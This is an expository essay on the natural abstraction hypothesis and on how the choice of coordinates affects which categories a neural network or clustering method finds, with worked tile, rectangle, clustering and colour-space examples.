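# Natural abstractions and the choice of representation basis

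## The question and the changes of coordinates it concerns

A natural abstraction is a low-dimensional summary of some part of the world that a wide variety of learning systems, including people, would arrive at independently. Whether many such summaries exist matters to AI research because people who want to understand or instruct a machine need to know whether its concepts match theirs. One difficulty is that a learned system such as a neural network encodes each input as a list of numbers, and many coordinate systems can express the same information. Some groupings of the inputs appear in all of these coordinate systems, while others appear only in some. So when a system seems to have formed a category, we can ask whether the category belongs to the information or only to the coordinates, and if only to the coordinates, what makes them special.

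Suppose a system encodes pictures of tiles by two numbers, one for size and one for pattern. A small plain tile gets (5, 0), a small striped tile (5, 5), a large plain tile (15, 0) and a large striped tile (15, 5). The small plain tile is 5 units from the small striped one and 10 from the large plain one, so a procedure that groups tiles by closeness will group them by size. Dividing the first number by five changes the tiles to (1, 0), (1, 5), (3, 0) and (3, 5). This loses no information, because multiplying by five recovers the original numbers. But the small plain tile is now 2 units from the large plain one and still 5 from the small striped one, so the same procedure will group the tiles by pattern.

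The list of numbers is a vector, and it is the system's representation of the input. A basis is the set of axes used to write the representation, and a change of basis rewrites the numbers but keeps the information. A category is a group of inputs that a system treats alike. The two plain tiles are the same two tiles in any coordinates, so every category survives as a set of inputs. But a change of coordinates may not preserve the feature of the representation that led the system to treat the tiles alike, such as their closeness or a value they share on one axis.

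### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, stated the hypothesis in three parts in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different kinds of minds will converge, provided they develop under selection pressure in this world. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions people use. The third is that they mostly come from information relevant at a distance, because very little of the information in any small chunk of the universe propagates to chunks far away. In a set of slides in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth states more briefly that "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts".

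His standard example is a water bottle. It contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, yet six numbers specify its position and orientation, and a lid that opens adds at most six more. Someone across the room who wants to predict where the bottle will be next needs little besides these numbers.

Wentworth argues that some constraint of this kind must exist, based on how children learn words. A child who hears "apple" once or twice while seeing an apple has more or less learned the word. By Wentworth's rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, and one or two examples cannot single out the right one. The child must therefore already have some notion of which groupings a word might refer to. This seems right, but it supports only part of the hypothesis. Children have similar brains and senses as well as a shared world, and the constraint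 could come from any of these.

Wentworth grants that good performance doesn't guarantee structured internal representations. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave optimally even though everything in between looks like noise. He expects the additional structure to come from selection for strategies that keep working when the data change a little, or that occupy broad regions of parameter space. At the time of the AXRP interview, he had theorems about how information propagates through a world with local interactions, but none about which class of agents would converge on the same abstractions.

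In this form the hypothesis is about information, and it does not depend on the basis used for the summary. Six numbers specify the bottle equally well in Cartesian or polar coordinates. The hypothesis does depend on how one divides the world into chunks and on what counts as far away. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagined a house with one antenna that beams out a television programme and another, pointing elsewhere, that beams out the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that one would find different abstractions along the two directions. The later theory of natural latents also assumes a division into parts, since a natural latent is a variable that one can recover from each of several parts of a system and that, once known, makes those parts independent of one another.

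### A ladder of changes

Researchers who compare networks have to decide which changes of coordinates to ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the usual choices, which form a nested series from reordering the axes up to general linear maps. One can extend the series to arbitrary re-encoding, meaning any reversible rewriting, however nonlinear.

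Each of these changes can be applied to the tiles. Reordering swaps the two numbers. A rotation, which here includes reflections, preserves all lengths and angles; one example sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). It can be followed by uniform scaling, such as doubling every number. An invertible linear map can stretch and shear, so it keeps straight lines straight but may change lengths and angles. The division by five in the opening example is such a map. One re-encoding replaces the second number y with 5 − y wherever the first number exceeds 10. This is reversible because the first number still identifies which tiles were altered.

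| Change | Small plain, small striped, large plain, large striped | Single axes | Distances | Cosines | Separation by a straight line | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the axes | (0, 5), (5, 5), (0, 15), (5, 15) | Yes, in a new order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation | (3, 4), (−1, 7), (9, 12), (5, 15) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | (6, 8), (−2, 14), (18, 24), (10, 30) | No | Ratios only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
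| Invertible linear map | (1, 0), (1, 5), (3, 0), (3, 5) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrary re-encoding | (5, 0), (5, 5), (15, 5), (15, 0) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"No" means that changes of this kind do not preserve the property in general, though a particular change may. For example, the division by five does not move the axes.

Rotation makes single axes lose their meaning. Before it, the second number was 0 for plain tiles and 5 for striped ones. Afterwards, the second number is 4 and 12 for the plain tiles and 7 and 15 for the striped ones, so no cut-off on it separates the two patterns. No cut-off on the first number separates them either. The pattern is still easy to recover, since −0.8 times the new first number plus 0.6 times the new second gives 0 for every plain tile and 5 for every striped one.

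The linear map also changes cosines. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a common similarity score that ignores their lengths. For the small plain and small striped tiles, it starts at 0.71 and is unchanged by rotation and doubling, but dividing the first number by five lowers it to 0.20. The linear map still preserves straight-line separation. If the rule w·h > c separates two groups of vectors h, and the map A turns each h into Ah, then the rule with weights A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w) gives exactly the same scores. After re-encoding, however, no straight line separates the plain tiles from the striped ones, because the plain tiles sit at diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle and the striped tiles at the other two.

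Moving the origin does not fit neatly into the series. Adding 5 to each tile's second number leaves all distances unchanged but lowers the cosine between the small and large plain tiles from 1 to 0.89. Cosines depend on where zero is, which is one reason to subtract the average before computing them.

No level of the ladder is right in every case. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating rotated versions of these embeddings as equivalent would ignore what makes them interpretable.

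### What a claim about representations has to name

Much disagreement about representations comes from leaving this choice unstated. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose that a claim about representations must name the object it concerns, the procedure that produces the object, the property it ascribes to the object, and the set of changes under which two representations count as the same. They focus on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features of the input as directions, but hold that the requirement does not depend on linearity.

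In the tile example, let the object be the displacement from plain to striped, and let the procedure be subtraction. The claim that this displacement is the same for small and large tiles holds under every linear map. For example, the displacement is (0, 5) for both sizes at the start and (−4, 3) for both after the rotation. Only the re-encoding makes the claim false, because it changes the displacement to (0, 5) for small tiles and (0, −5) for large ones. The claim that going from plain to striped is a shorter step than going from small to large is true at the start, when the lengths are 5 and 10, and stays true under rotation and uniform scaling. It is false after the division by five, when the lengths are 5 and 2. The claim that the plain-to-striped step has a length of exactly 5 does not survive even uniform scaling.

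Yao and colleagues put the general condition in two equations. Write φ for the representation, g for a change of coordinates, F for the procedure, m for an object it yields and P for the property. Then they require

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

In words, changing coordinates and then extracting the object must give the same result as extracting the object and then changing coordinates. The property must also hold of the changed object exactly when it holds of the original. Then P(F(g·φ)) = P(F(φ)), so whether the property holds does not depend on the analyst's choice of coordinates.

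They name the object separately because two objects stored as the same numbers can transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we divide the first coordinate by five. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (0.2, 1). But a probe, which is a set of weights that an analyst has fitted to read some property off the representation, must change from (1, 1) to (5, 1) to give the same readings as before. Researchers nonetheless compare probes with displacements by cosine, and Yao and colleagues show that this makes sense only after one has fixed a geometry and allowed only the coordinate changes that preserve it.

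A larger set of changes leaves fewer properties to report, because a reportable property must be the same in every representation the changes produce, and each added change may alter it. A property that stays the same under a larger set is a stronger finding, so Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest set of changes under which it holds.

If the set of coordinate changes is too large, however, it leaves nothing of interest. With only the two small tiles, (5, 0) and (5, 5), some invertible linear map takes them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another takes them to any other pair of vectors that do not lie on one line through the origin. A similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give all these pairs the same score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove the general result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. When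 representations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any such measure gives the same score to all representations in which the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, so two such networks would count as agreeing whatever they had learned.

### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is privileged if the data, the senses, the architecture or the training procedure singles it out, rather than the analyst's choice. The term comes from work on interpreting networks, where it has a somewhat narrower sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains it with an example of a basis that is not privileged. If an invertible linear map M is applied to a set of word embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that come next, the two cancel, and the result is an identical model with different axes. For example, if the next layer computes x + 2y, it gives 15 for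 the small striped tile at (5, 5). Dividing the first coordinate by five moves the tile to (1, 5), and the compensating weights compute 5x + 2y, which is again 15. There is no reason to expect either pair of axes to mean anything in particular.

An activation function usually prevents this cancellation. The common function ReLU replaces each negative coordinate with zero. It leaves the small striped tile at (5, 5) unchanged, but the rotated version (−1, 7) becomes (0, 7), and undoing the rotation then gives (5.6, 4.2), so the rotated network computes a different function. Reordering the axes and stretching each one by its own positive factor still cancel, so ReLU singles out the axes but not a unit of length along them. The two sets of tile coordinates in the opening example could occur inside two ReLU networks that compute the same function. Elhage and colleagues call such axes neurons,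 and say that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes but does not guarantee that they will.

Yao and colleagues use the cancellation argument to set a minimum requirement. If an architecture permits a change that leaves the computed function unchanged, any claim about that function must still hold after the change. Their example is attention, the operation by which a transformer network relates one word to others. Attention depends on products between "query" vectors and "key" vectors, so any invertible linear map can be applied to the keys if the queries are changed to compensate. (A common method of encoding word order, which rotates both, narrows the permitted maps but still allows stretching some directions more than others.) These maps can change the angle between two keys, so that angle is not a property of the function the model computes.

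One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about a real artefact. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such facts concern the weights together with the procedure that produced them, and that generalising requires showing the same geometry across several training runs. This is a good reply, but it also shows that their framework cannot by itself settle whether a basis is privileged. The framework identifies which changes of coordinates the architecture makes harmless, but whether training favours some of these equivalent coordinates is an empirical question.

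There is evidence that the choice of coordinates affects what a network learns. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most, so a network trained in stretched coordinates would have learned differently. They argue that rotation makes no such difference, provided that the initial random weights favour no direction. This applies to plain gradient descent, but may not hold for its variants. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The architecture gives single coordinates of this vector almost no special role, yet in trained models a few of them take extreme values, up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this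 to Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the update to each coordinate separately, though they do not claim to have ruled out every other cause. If they are right, the basis is privileged because of a detail of the optimiser that is unrelated to the data.

The usage of "privileged" is not entirely settled. In a 2026 forum post, Guda applies the term to the geometry around the direction of whichever word a model is about to predict. That direction changes from one prediction to the next, so it is not a fixed set of axes. Guda also asks what researchers should require before they use the term.

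### Three questions in one

Asking whether a system's categories are natural combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether a category survives redescription, which always depends on which changes of description are allowed. For example, "striped" survives every linear change of coordinates if it is defined as one side of a straight line, but a change of units can make it appear or disappear if it is defined as a cluster of neighbouring points.

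When a category does not survive some change of coordinates, we have to ask whether anything rules out that change by singling out one basis. If nothing does, the category depends on the analyst's choice of basis. Otherwise, it matters what singles out the basis, because the world might impose it on any learner, or it might only result from training with Adam.

Another question is whether separately trained systems single out the same basis. ReLU privileges the axes of two networks equally, but it doesn't make an axis of one correspond to any axis of the other. Convergence, the tendency of separately trained models to form similar representations, is therefore a further fact, if it occurs, and it always depends on a measure of similarity. Yao and colleagues similarly object that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which different models approach one shared representation, leaves open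 which changes of coordinates the agreement is supposed to allow.

Differences in what systems can sense complicate this further. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore, one of which sees through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first forms a category for blue and the second does not. According to the essay, this would probably not count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the difference so obviously comes from the cameras. That is reasonable in this case, but if defenders can always attribute a failure to converge to some difference in what the systems observed, the hypothesis is very hard to test unless they specify beforehand how much the systems' observations must have in common.

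## Clusters of points under different coordinates

Grouping points that lie close together is perhaps the simplest way to get categories from data, and many accounts of natural categories rely on it. The tile example showed that stretching one axis can change which points are close. Clustering methods make it possible to state this effect precisely, and they differ in which changes of coordinates leave the clusters unchanged.

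### Four points and a change of units

The points (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2) are the corners of a rectangle 3 units wide and 2 high. K-means, a standard method, divides data into k clusters, with k chosen by the analyst. It looks for the division with the smallest squared error, the sum of the squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster. For k = 2, splitting the points into left and right pairs puts the means at (0, 1) and (3, 1). Every point is then 1 unit from its mean, so the error is 4. Splitting them into top and bottom pairs puts the means at (1.5, 2) and (1.5, 0). Every point is then 1.5 units from its mean, so the error is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The other divisions also have errors above 4 (8.67 for isolating one corner and 13 for pairing opposite corners), so k-means finds a left cluster and a right cluster.

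Now suppose the horizontal coordinate is a length in feet and the vertical one a weight in pounds. Converting feet to yards divides the horizontal coordinate by 3. The error of the left/right split stays at 4, because the two objects in each pair differ only in weight, but the error of the top/bottom split falls to 4 × 0.25 = 1. K-means will now group the objects by weight, although the objects have not changed.

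| Coordinates | Width × height | Left/right error | Top/bottom error | K-means finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 2 | 4 | 9 | Left and right |
| Rotated by any angle | 3 × 2, tilted | 4 | 9 | Left and right |
| Horizontal coordinate divided by 3 | 1 × 2 | 4 | 1 | Top and bottom |
| Both axes rescaled to equal variance | 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | A tie |

For four points at the corners of a rectangle of width w and height h, the left/right split has an error of h² and the top/bottom split has an error of w², so k-means cuts across the longer side. Rotation makes no difference because it doesn't change the side lengths.

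Analysts often rescale every axis to equal variance before clustering, so that the result no longer depends on the original units. Here, rescaling turns the rectangle into a square, and the two splits tie. The horizontal coordinate varied more than the vertical one because the left pair was far from the right pair, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference along with the units.

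Two axes sometimes have a natural relative scale. If both coordinates were distances on the ground, converting only one of them to yards would be a mistake, because a foot is the same length in every direction. No such fact determines how an axis in feet should be scaled relative to an axis in pounds.

### Clusters that carry their own shape

A Gaussian mixture model avoids the dependence on units by giving each cluster its own shape. It treats the data as draws from several bell-shaped distributions, called components. Component j has a share π_j of the data, a mean μ_j and a covariance matrix S_j, which records how widely the component spreads in each direction. If N(x; μ, S) is the density of such a distribution at x, then the probability that a point x came from component j is

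r_j(x) = π_j N(x; μ_j, S_j) / [π_1 N(x; μ_1, S_1) + π_2 N(x; μ_2, S_2) + …].

Suppose we apply an invertible linear map A to the data, and replace each μ_j with Aμ_j and each S_j with A S_j Aᵀ. This divides every density in the formula by |det A|, which cancels. It also multiplies the likelihood of n data points by |det A|⁻ⁿ, whatever the parameters, so the best-fitting parameters in the old coordinates, transformed this way, are the best-fitting ones in the new coordinates. The clusters are therefore the same. For example, if a component has a standard deviation of 1 foot, a point 2 feet from its mean is 2 standard deviations away. In yards, the distance is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 1/3, so the point is still 2 standard deviations from the mean.

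The argument holds only if the components have full covariances, so that each can stretch and tilt freely. If the components must all be round and equally wide, the method behaves much like k-means, and its clusters depend on the units. If the components can stretch along the axes but not tilt, the clusters stay the same when the units change but generally not when the data are rotated, which is the reverse of k-means.

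A clustering method that is unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between some splits, as the four corners show. The map (x, y) → (1.5y, 2x/3) swaps (0, 2) with (3, 0) and leaves the other two corners where they are. The set of points stays the same, but the left/right split becomes the top/bottom split and vice versa, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. A Gaussian mixture, for example, can fit either split infinitely well by flattening each component onto the line through its pair of points. Larger samples usually avoid this problem because the gap between groups can be measured relative to the spread within each group.

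### Re-encodings that dissolve clusters

A nonlinear re-encoding can remove clusters entirely, as well as change which ones a method prefers. Suppose we define a cluster as a dense region separated from other dense regions by a sparse one. Let 45% of a population have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10% between 1 and 2, and 45% between 2 and 3. This population has two clusters, separated by the sparse range from 1 to 2. Now replace each value x with F(x), the share of the population at or below x. The range from 0 to 1 becomes 0 to 0.45, the gap becomes 0.45 to 0.55, and the range from 2 to 3 becomes 0.55 to 1. Each range now holds a share of the population equal to its length, so the density is the same everywhere and there are no clusters. The change is reversible because F increases throughout the range from 0 to 3.

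The same construction works in any number of dimensions. One replaces the first coordinate with its rank in the population, as above, and then replaces each further coordinate with its rank among objects that share the values of the earlier ones:

u₁ = F(x₁), u₂ = F(x₂ | x₁), u₃ = F(x₃ | x₁, x₂), …

The construction spreads any continuous distribution with positive density evenly over a cube. Running it backwards towards a different distribution can also create clusters where there were none. For instance, a re-encoding that stretches the range between the 20th and 30th percentiles (about 0.44 to 0.67 in the original numbers) opens a gap in the middle of the old left-hand cluster.

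Writing down such a map requires knowing where the clusters are, because the slope of F at each value is the density there. An arbitrary measuring instrument is therefore unlikely to erase them. Image-editing software does apply this map to the brightness of pixels, however, to improve contrast, a technique called histogram equalisation. We also can't exclude the map as contrived or too complex without first saying in which coordinates we measure complexity. Someone who had always worked with the evenly spread numbers would regard the original ones as the product of an odd transformation, much as a speaker of Nelson Goodman's invented colour language, which has the predicate "grue", would regard "green" as the odd word.

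The theory of natural latents defines clusters through conditional independence between parts, which avoids this particular problem as long as the re-encoding does not mix the parts. The map above mixes them, since the new second coordinate depends on the old first one.

### Counting shared properties

If we drop coordinates and measure similarity by counting all the properties that two objects share, every pair of distinguishable objects is equally similar. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved this in the 1960s. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this measure an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) reconstructs the proof and examines ways to avoid its conclusion.

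The quickest version comes from Goodman. Every subset of n objects counts as a property, that of belonging to the subset. Any two objects then share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because a subset containing both can include or exclude each of the other n − 2 objects. If the rectangle's left corners are a and b and its right corners are c and d, then a and b share the four properties {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c, d}. a and c also share four properties, as do a and d. Blumson measures the degree of resemblance by dividing the number of properties two objects share by the number that at least one of them has. Each object has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks, so the result is 2ⁿ⁻² / (3 × 2ⁿ⁻²) = 1/3 for every pair.

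The theorem also applies to lists of features. Suppose we describe objects by three yes/no features, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The objects 000 and 001 differ on one feature, while 000 and 111 differ on three. But there are 256 yes/no questions about these features, such as "Is exactly one of them present?", if we count questions that always have the same answer as one question. For any two different objects, the answers differ on exactly 128 of them. The first pair looked more alike only because we counted three of the 256 questions and ignored the rest.

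One can object that most of these subsets do not correspond to real properties, but it is hard to specify which ones do. Blumson shows that if we count only the properties that something has, every pair still scores 1/3. If we count only the most specific properties, no two different objects share any, so every pair scores zero. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted "and" combinations of properties (when something has both) but excluded "or" combinations. However, a property a is logically equivalent to "a or (a and b)", so it counts as an excluded "or" combination whenever an object has both a and some different property b. On Armstrong's rules each object can therefore have only one property, and the score is zero again. Blumson claims that these failures are not a coincidence, but does not claim that every restricted list of properties must fail.

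Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give them different weights. A restricted list is then a special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. For the four corners, putting all the weight on {a, b} and {c, d} makes each object resemble the one above or below it, and putting it all on {a, c} and {b, d} makes each resemble the one beside it. Stretching an axis has a similar effect, because it gives differences along that axis more weight. Blumson argues on logical grounds that an "and" combination should weigh at least as much as either of its parts, and an "or" combination no more than either. Many weightings satisfy these constraints. For example, "red or orange" can outweigh "yellow or purple" even if all four colours weigh the same. Goodman thought that the weights reflect what people find important, whereas David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more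 natural than others. The theorem shows that similarity needs a weighting, but it does not show that all weightings are equally good.

### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

Another result that might seem to settle the matter concerns clustering methods themselves. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers methods that take the distances between all pairs of points and return a division into clusters. Three conditions look reasonable:

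- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the clusters.
- Richness: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if a method finds certain clusters, and we then shrink distances inside them and enlarge distances between them, it finds the same clusters again.

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. Richness implies that some set of distances D leads the method to put every point in its own cluster, and some other set E leads it to put at least two points together. If we multiply all the distances in E by a large enough number, each exceeds the corresponding distance in D, and by scale invariance the method still puts those two points together. But we can also get these distances by enlarging every distance in D. Since all the distances in D are between clusters, consistency requires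 the method to keep every point separate, which is a contradiction.

Giving up one condition often does little harm. For example, single linkage starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest, stopping when k clusters remain. It satisfies scale invariance and consistency, and it lacks richness only because the analyst has fixed the number of clusters. K-means lacks richness for the same reason, and Kleinberg shows that it can also violate consistency.

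The theorem does not imply that clusters are arbitrary. It also has little bearing on the choice of axes, because it takes the distances as given and its scale condition covers only multiplying them all by the same factor. Single linkage with k = 2 joins the corners that are 2 apart in the original rectangle, which gives the left/right split. After the conversion to yards, it joins the corners that are 1 apart, which gives the top/bottom split. Consistency does not prevent this change, because it applies only when distances between clusters stay the same or grow, and the conversion brings the left and right clusters closer together. A method can therefore satisfy both the scale condition and consistency and still produce a different split when one axis changes units.

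### Categories as clusters in thingspace

People nonetheless agree fairly well about which animals are dogs and which are birds. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains such categories in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* by imagining a space with at least one dimension for every distinct characteristic of an object. A robin is a point with coordinates for its mass, volume, shape, colour and each base of its DNA. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters near one another, while penguins and ostriches lie further out. In Yudkowsky's account, the clusters exist in the world before people observe them and form the category "bird". The definition "feathered flying things" still works even though penguins don't fly, because its purpose is to direct a listener to the cluster.

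This explains well why categories have blurred edges, but not where the distances come from. Yudkowsky maps the birds using a measure of distance that matches human perception of similarity as closely as possible. The clusters therefore partly reflect human perception, so we cannot use them to show that perception tracks clusters that exist independently of it.

Adding more dimensions does not make the space neutral either, because a redundant axis gives extra weight to the properties it repeats. Yudkowsky notes that the space would be redundant, with separate dimensions for mass, volume and density. Suppose we measure all three on logarithmic scales, so that log mass is the sum of log volume and log density. If two objects differ by 1 in both log volume and log density, their squared distance on those two axes is 1 + 1 = 2, whether the differences are in the same direction or in opposite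 directions. Adding the log mass axis provides no new information, but it raises the squared distance to 1 + 1 + 2² = 6 when the differences are in the same direction and leaves it at 2 when they are in opposite directions.

In *Natural Latents* (2024), Wentworth has an imaginary researcher point out that different axes for thingspace would give very different clusters. Wentworth answers that people can recognize a dog in many ways, including by its face, fur, bark and genome, and that clustering animals by either genome or visible features produces a cluster of dogs. The exact choice of axes therefore shouldn't matter much if one chooses a wide variety of typical ones. Wentworth allows that this fails in some cases, but regards them as exceptions.

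Wentworth also considers a worry about circularity. The cluster of dogs determines the general properties of dogs, such as their average size, but those properties also determine which animals belong to the cluster. Wentworth says ordinary clustering methods work this way. They assign points to clusters using current estimates of each cluster's properties, re-estimate those properties from the assigned points, and repeat until nothing changes.

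A commenter replied that the clustering argument only moves the problem to the choice of axes. There are nearly infinitely many, and one must already understand what dogs are like to know that fur, bark and genome are worth looking at. The commenter agreed it is an interesting fact about abstractions that clusters stay stable across axes we already know are relevant, but said this doesn't explain how we knew which axes were relevant.

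Wentworth answered by separating the circularity of the definitions from the choice of axes. Suppose we define x as f(y) and y as g(x). If g is the inverse of f, as with x = 2y and y = x/2, the second equation repeats the first and x can be any number. But the pair x = 2y and y = x − 3 has only one solution, x = 6 and y = 3, although each equation still refers to the other variable. Clustering is like the second pair. The data and the clusters' properties determine the memberships, and the data and the memberships determine the properties. There may be several solutions, but usually only a few. Wentworth conceded that the choice of axes is "a separate degree of freedom", and there the argument depends on robustness.

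The four corners support the reply on circularity. If k-means starts from the means (0, 1) and (3, 1), it splits the points into left and right, recomputes the same means and stops. If it starts from (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 2), it splits them into top and bottom and again stops. Both splits remain solutions however we stretch the axes, and stretching only changes which has the smaller error. To that extent, Wentworth is right that there is a short list of candidates in the data. But the commenter is also right, because the choice between them still depends on the units.

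In the same essay, Wentworth distinguishes changing a category from relabelling data. If minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, people can change the clusters by building new kinds of vehicles, but not by deciding to view the same vehicles differently. This is not quite true with only two axes, since converting feet to yards regrouped the objects without changing any of them. Wentworth's distinction therefore also depends on the clusters being robust to the choice of axes.

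### When many axes agree

We can use a simple model to test how far robustness goes. Suppose two kinds of animal are equally common. On every measured feature, their averages differ by one standard deviation, and within each kind the features vary independently of one another. The best dividing line on a single feature misplaces 31% of the animals. With m features, the averages of the two kinds are √m standard deviations apart, and the best rule misplaces a share Φ(−√m/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 16% for 4 features, 2.3% for 16 and 0.02% for 50. Given enough animals, two observers who each measure 50 features, with none in common, will find clusters that differ on fewer than one animal in 2,000.

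The clusters also withstand moderate stretching. If the stretch factors are s₁, s₂ and so on, k-means performs about as well as it would with

(s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)

unstretched features. With 100 features, half of them stretched threefold, this comes to about 61, and k-means still misplaces fewer than one animal in 10,000. But if we stretch just one of the 100 features a hundredfold, the number falls to about 1, and k-means again misplaces some 31%. So when features are numerous, their relative scales need only be roughly comparable.

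This supports Wentworth's argument, and dogs may well be such a case. The model also shows that the argument needs nearly all the features to indicate the same division. Consider equal numbers of bats, horses, sparrows and ostriches. Features that reflect ancestry separate the mammals from the birds, while features that reflect flight separate the bats and sparrows from the horses and ostriches. Suppose that each feature again separates its two groups by one unit. An observer who measures 90 ancestry features and 40 flight features will find the averages of the four species at the corners of a rectangle with sides √90 and √40, a ratio of 3 to 2, as in the original four-point example. K-means with two clusters will then separate mammals from birds. An observer who measures 10 ancestry features and 40 flight features will get sides in the ratio 1 to 2, and will separate the animals that fly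 from those that don't. Neither observer has stretched any axis. A defender could correctly point out that both would find the same four species if they asked for four clusters, but they would still combine those species into different broader categories.

In Yudkowsky's thingspace, animals would cluster mainly by ancestry, but only because every base of DNA gets its own axis while wingspan, say, gets just one. Counting every possible feature would not remove the need for such decisions, since by Watanabe's theorem all pairs of animals would then be equally similar. In a comment on *The conversation*, a written exchange with Wentworth, his interlocutor similarly argues that we can't identify natural ways of dividing up the world by how many other divisions they help to predict or control. The interlocutor says this test fails "by combinatorics", because for any division one can construct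 just as many others that depend on it.

Wentworth's argument therefore relies on a typical variety of axes, not all of them, and what is typical depends on the observer. In *The conversation* he agrees that observers with different senses might form different abstractions, but he expects the differences to shrink among generally capable systems. Such systems often don't know in advance what they will need to predict, so they have reason to track many things and pick up new abstractions when necessary. His interlocutor adds that they can build instruments, such as thermal cameras, to detect what their senses miss. This is a plausible reason to expect observers' features to overlap more as the observers become more capable, but the exchange includes no measurement of the overlap.

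Adding features also helps less when they vary together within a kind. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.25 among animals of the same kind, perhaps because larger animals have larger values of everything. With 100 features, the best rule still puts 16% of the animals in the wrong kind, about the same as with 4 independent features, and adding more such features would barely lower that share. As part of his account, Wentworth expects many of a dog's properties to become independent once we know that it is a dog. Where that is false, a long list of features can be about as informative as a short list of independent ones.

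Clusters are not robust to a change of coordinates when no gap separates the kinds. Buckner argues in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* that the choice of similarity criteria becomes arbitrary where series of slightly modified intermediate forms are common. This is a familiar problem with biological species, and Buckner finds it in psychology too, for example when people gradually revise their concepts as they acquire expertise. Suppose forms are spread evenly along a scale t from 0 to 1. An observer who measures t and runs k-means with two clusters will divide them at 0.5. An observer whose instruments respond to t² will divide them at about 0.64 by the same method, so the two disagree about 14% of the forms even though they rank them in the same order. If no forms existed between 0.4 and 0.7, both observers would place the boundary in that gap and their categories would be identical.

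## Colour names across human languages

Colours, like the evenly spread forms, shade into one another without gaps, so observers with different instruments have the least reason to draw the same boundaries here. Some languages do divide colours very differently. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one name for most of what English speakers call green and blue, and Zuni has one word for yellow and orange. Yet speakers of unrelated languages often put the boundaries in similar places. Colour is a convenient case because three numbers are enough to describe a colour, and several standard coordinate systems exist for them.

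### From a spectrum to three numbers

A light has some power at every wavelength. Measured at each nanometre from 380 to 750, it amounts to 371 numbers. The retina has three classes of cone cell, and Griffin and Mylonas (2019), in *Categorical colour geometry*, describe how these reduce the spectrum to three responses. If I(λ) is the power at wavelength λ and L(λ), M(λ) and S(λ) are the sensitivities of the three classes, the responses are

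l = ∫ L(λ) I(λ) dλ, m = ∫ M(λ) I(λ) dλ, s = ∫ S(λ) I(λ) dλ.

Two lights that produce the same three responses look the same, however much their spectra differ. Reducing 371 numbers to three loses information, so this step is not a change of coordinates. An animal with different pigments would lose different information.

The three responses allow some comparisons without any further choice. Mixing two lights adds their responses, and one can tell whether two colour differences are parallel and, if so, which is larger. But Griffin and Mylonas point out that this structure gives no way to compare the sizes of differences that are not parallel, just as there is no way to compare feet with pounds.

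The familiar colour spaces each supply a common scale, and they do it differently. RGB gives the strengths of a screen's red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. Hue-saturation-brightness (HSB) rewrites these three values. Brightness is the largest of them, saturation is the gap between the largest and the smallest divided by the largest, and hue is a position on a circle. CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976, starts from three fixed linear combinations of the cone responses, X, Y and Z, each divided by its value for white:

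L* = 116 f(Y) − 16, a* = 500 [f(X) − f(Y)], b* = 200 [f(Y) − f(Z)].

Here f is the cube root, except near zero, where it is a straight line. L* is lightness, a* runs roughly from green to red, and b* runs roughly from blue to yellow. The designers chose the formulas so that the straight-line distance between two colours would approximate how different they look. For colours that a screen can show, all three systems carry the same information, and converting between them re-encodes it nonlinearly.

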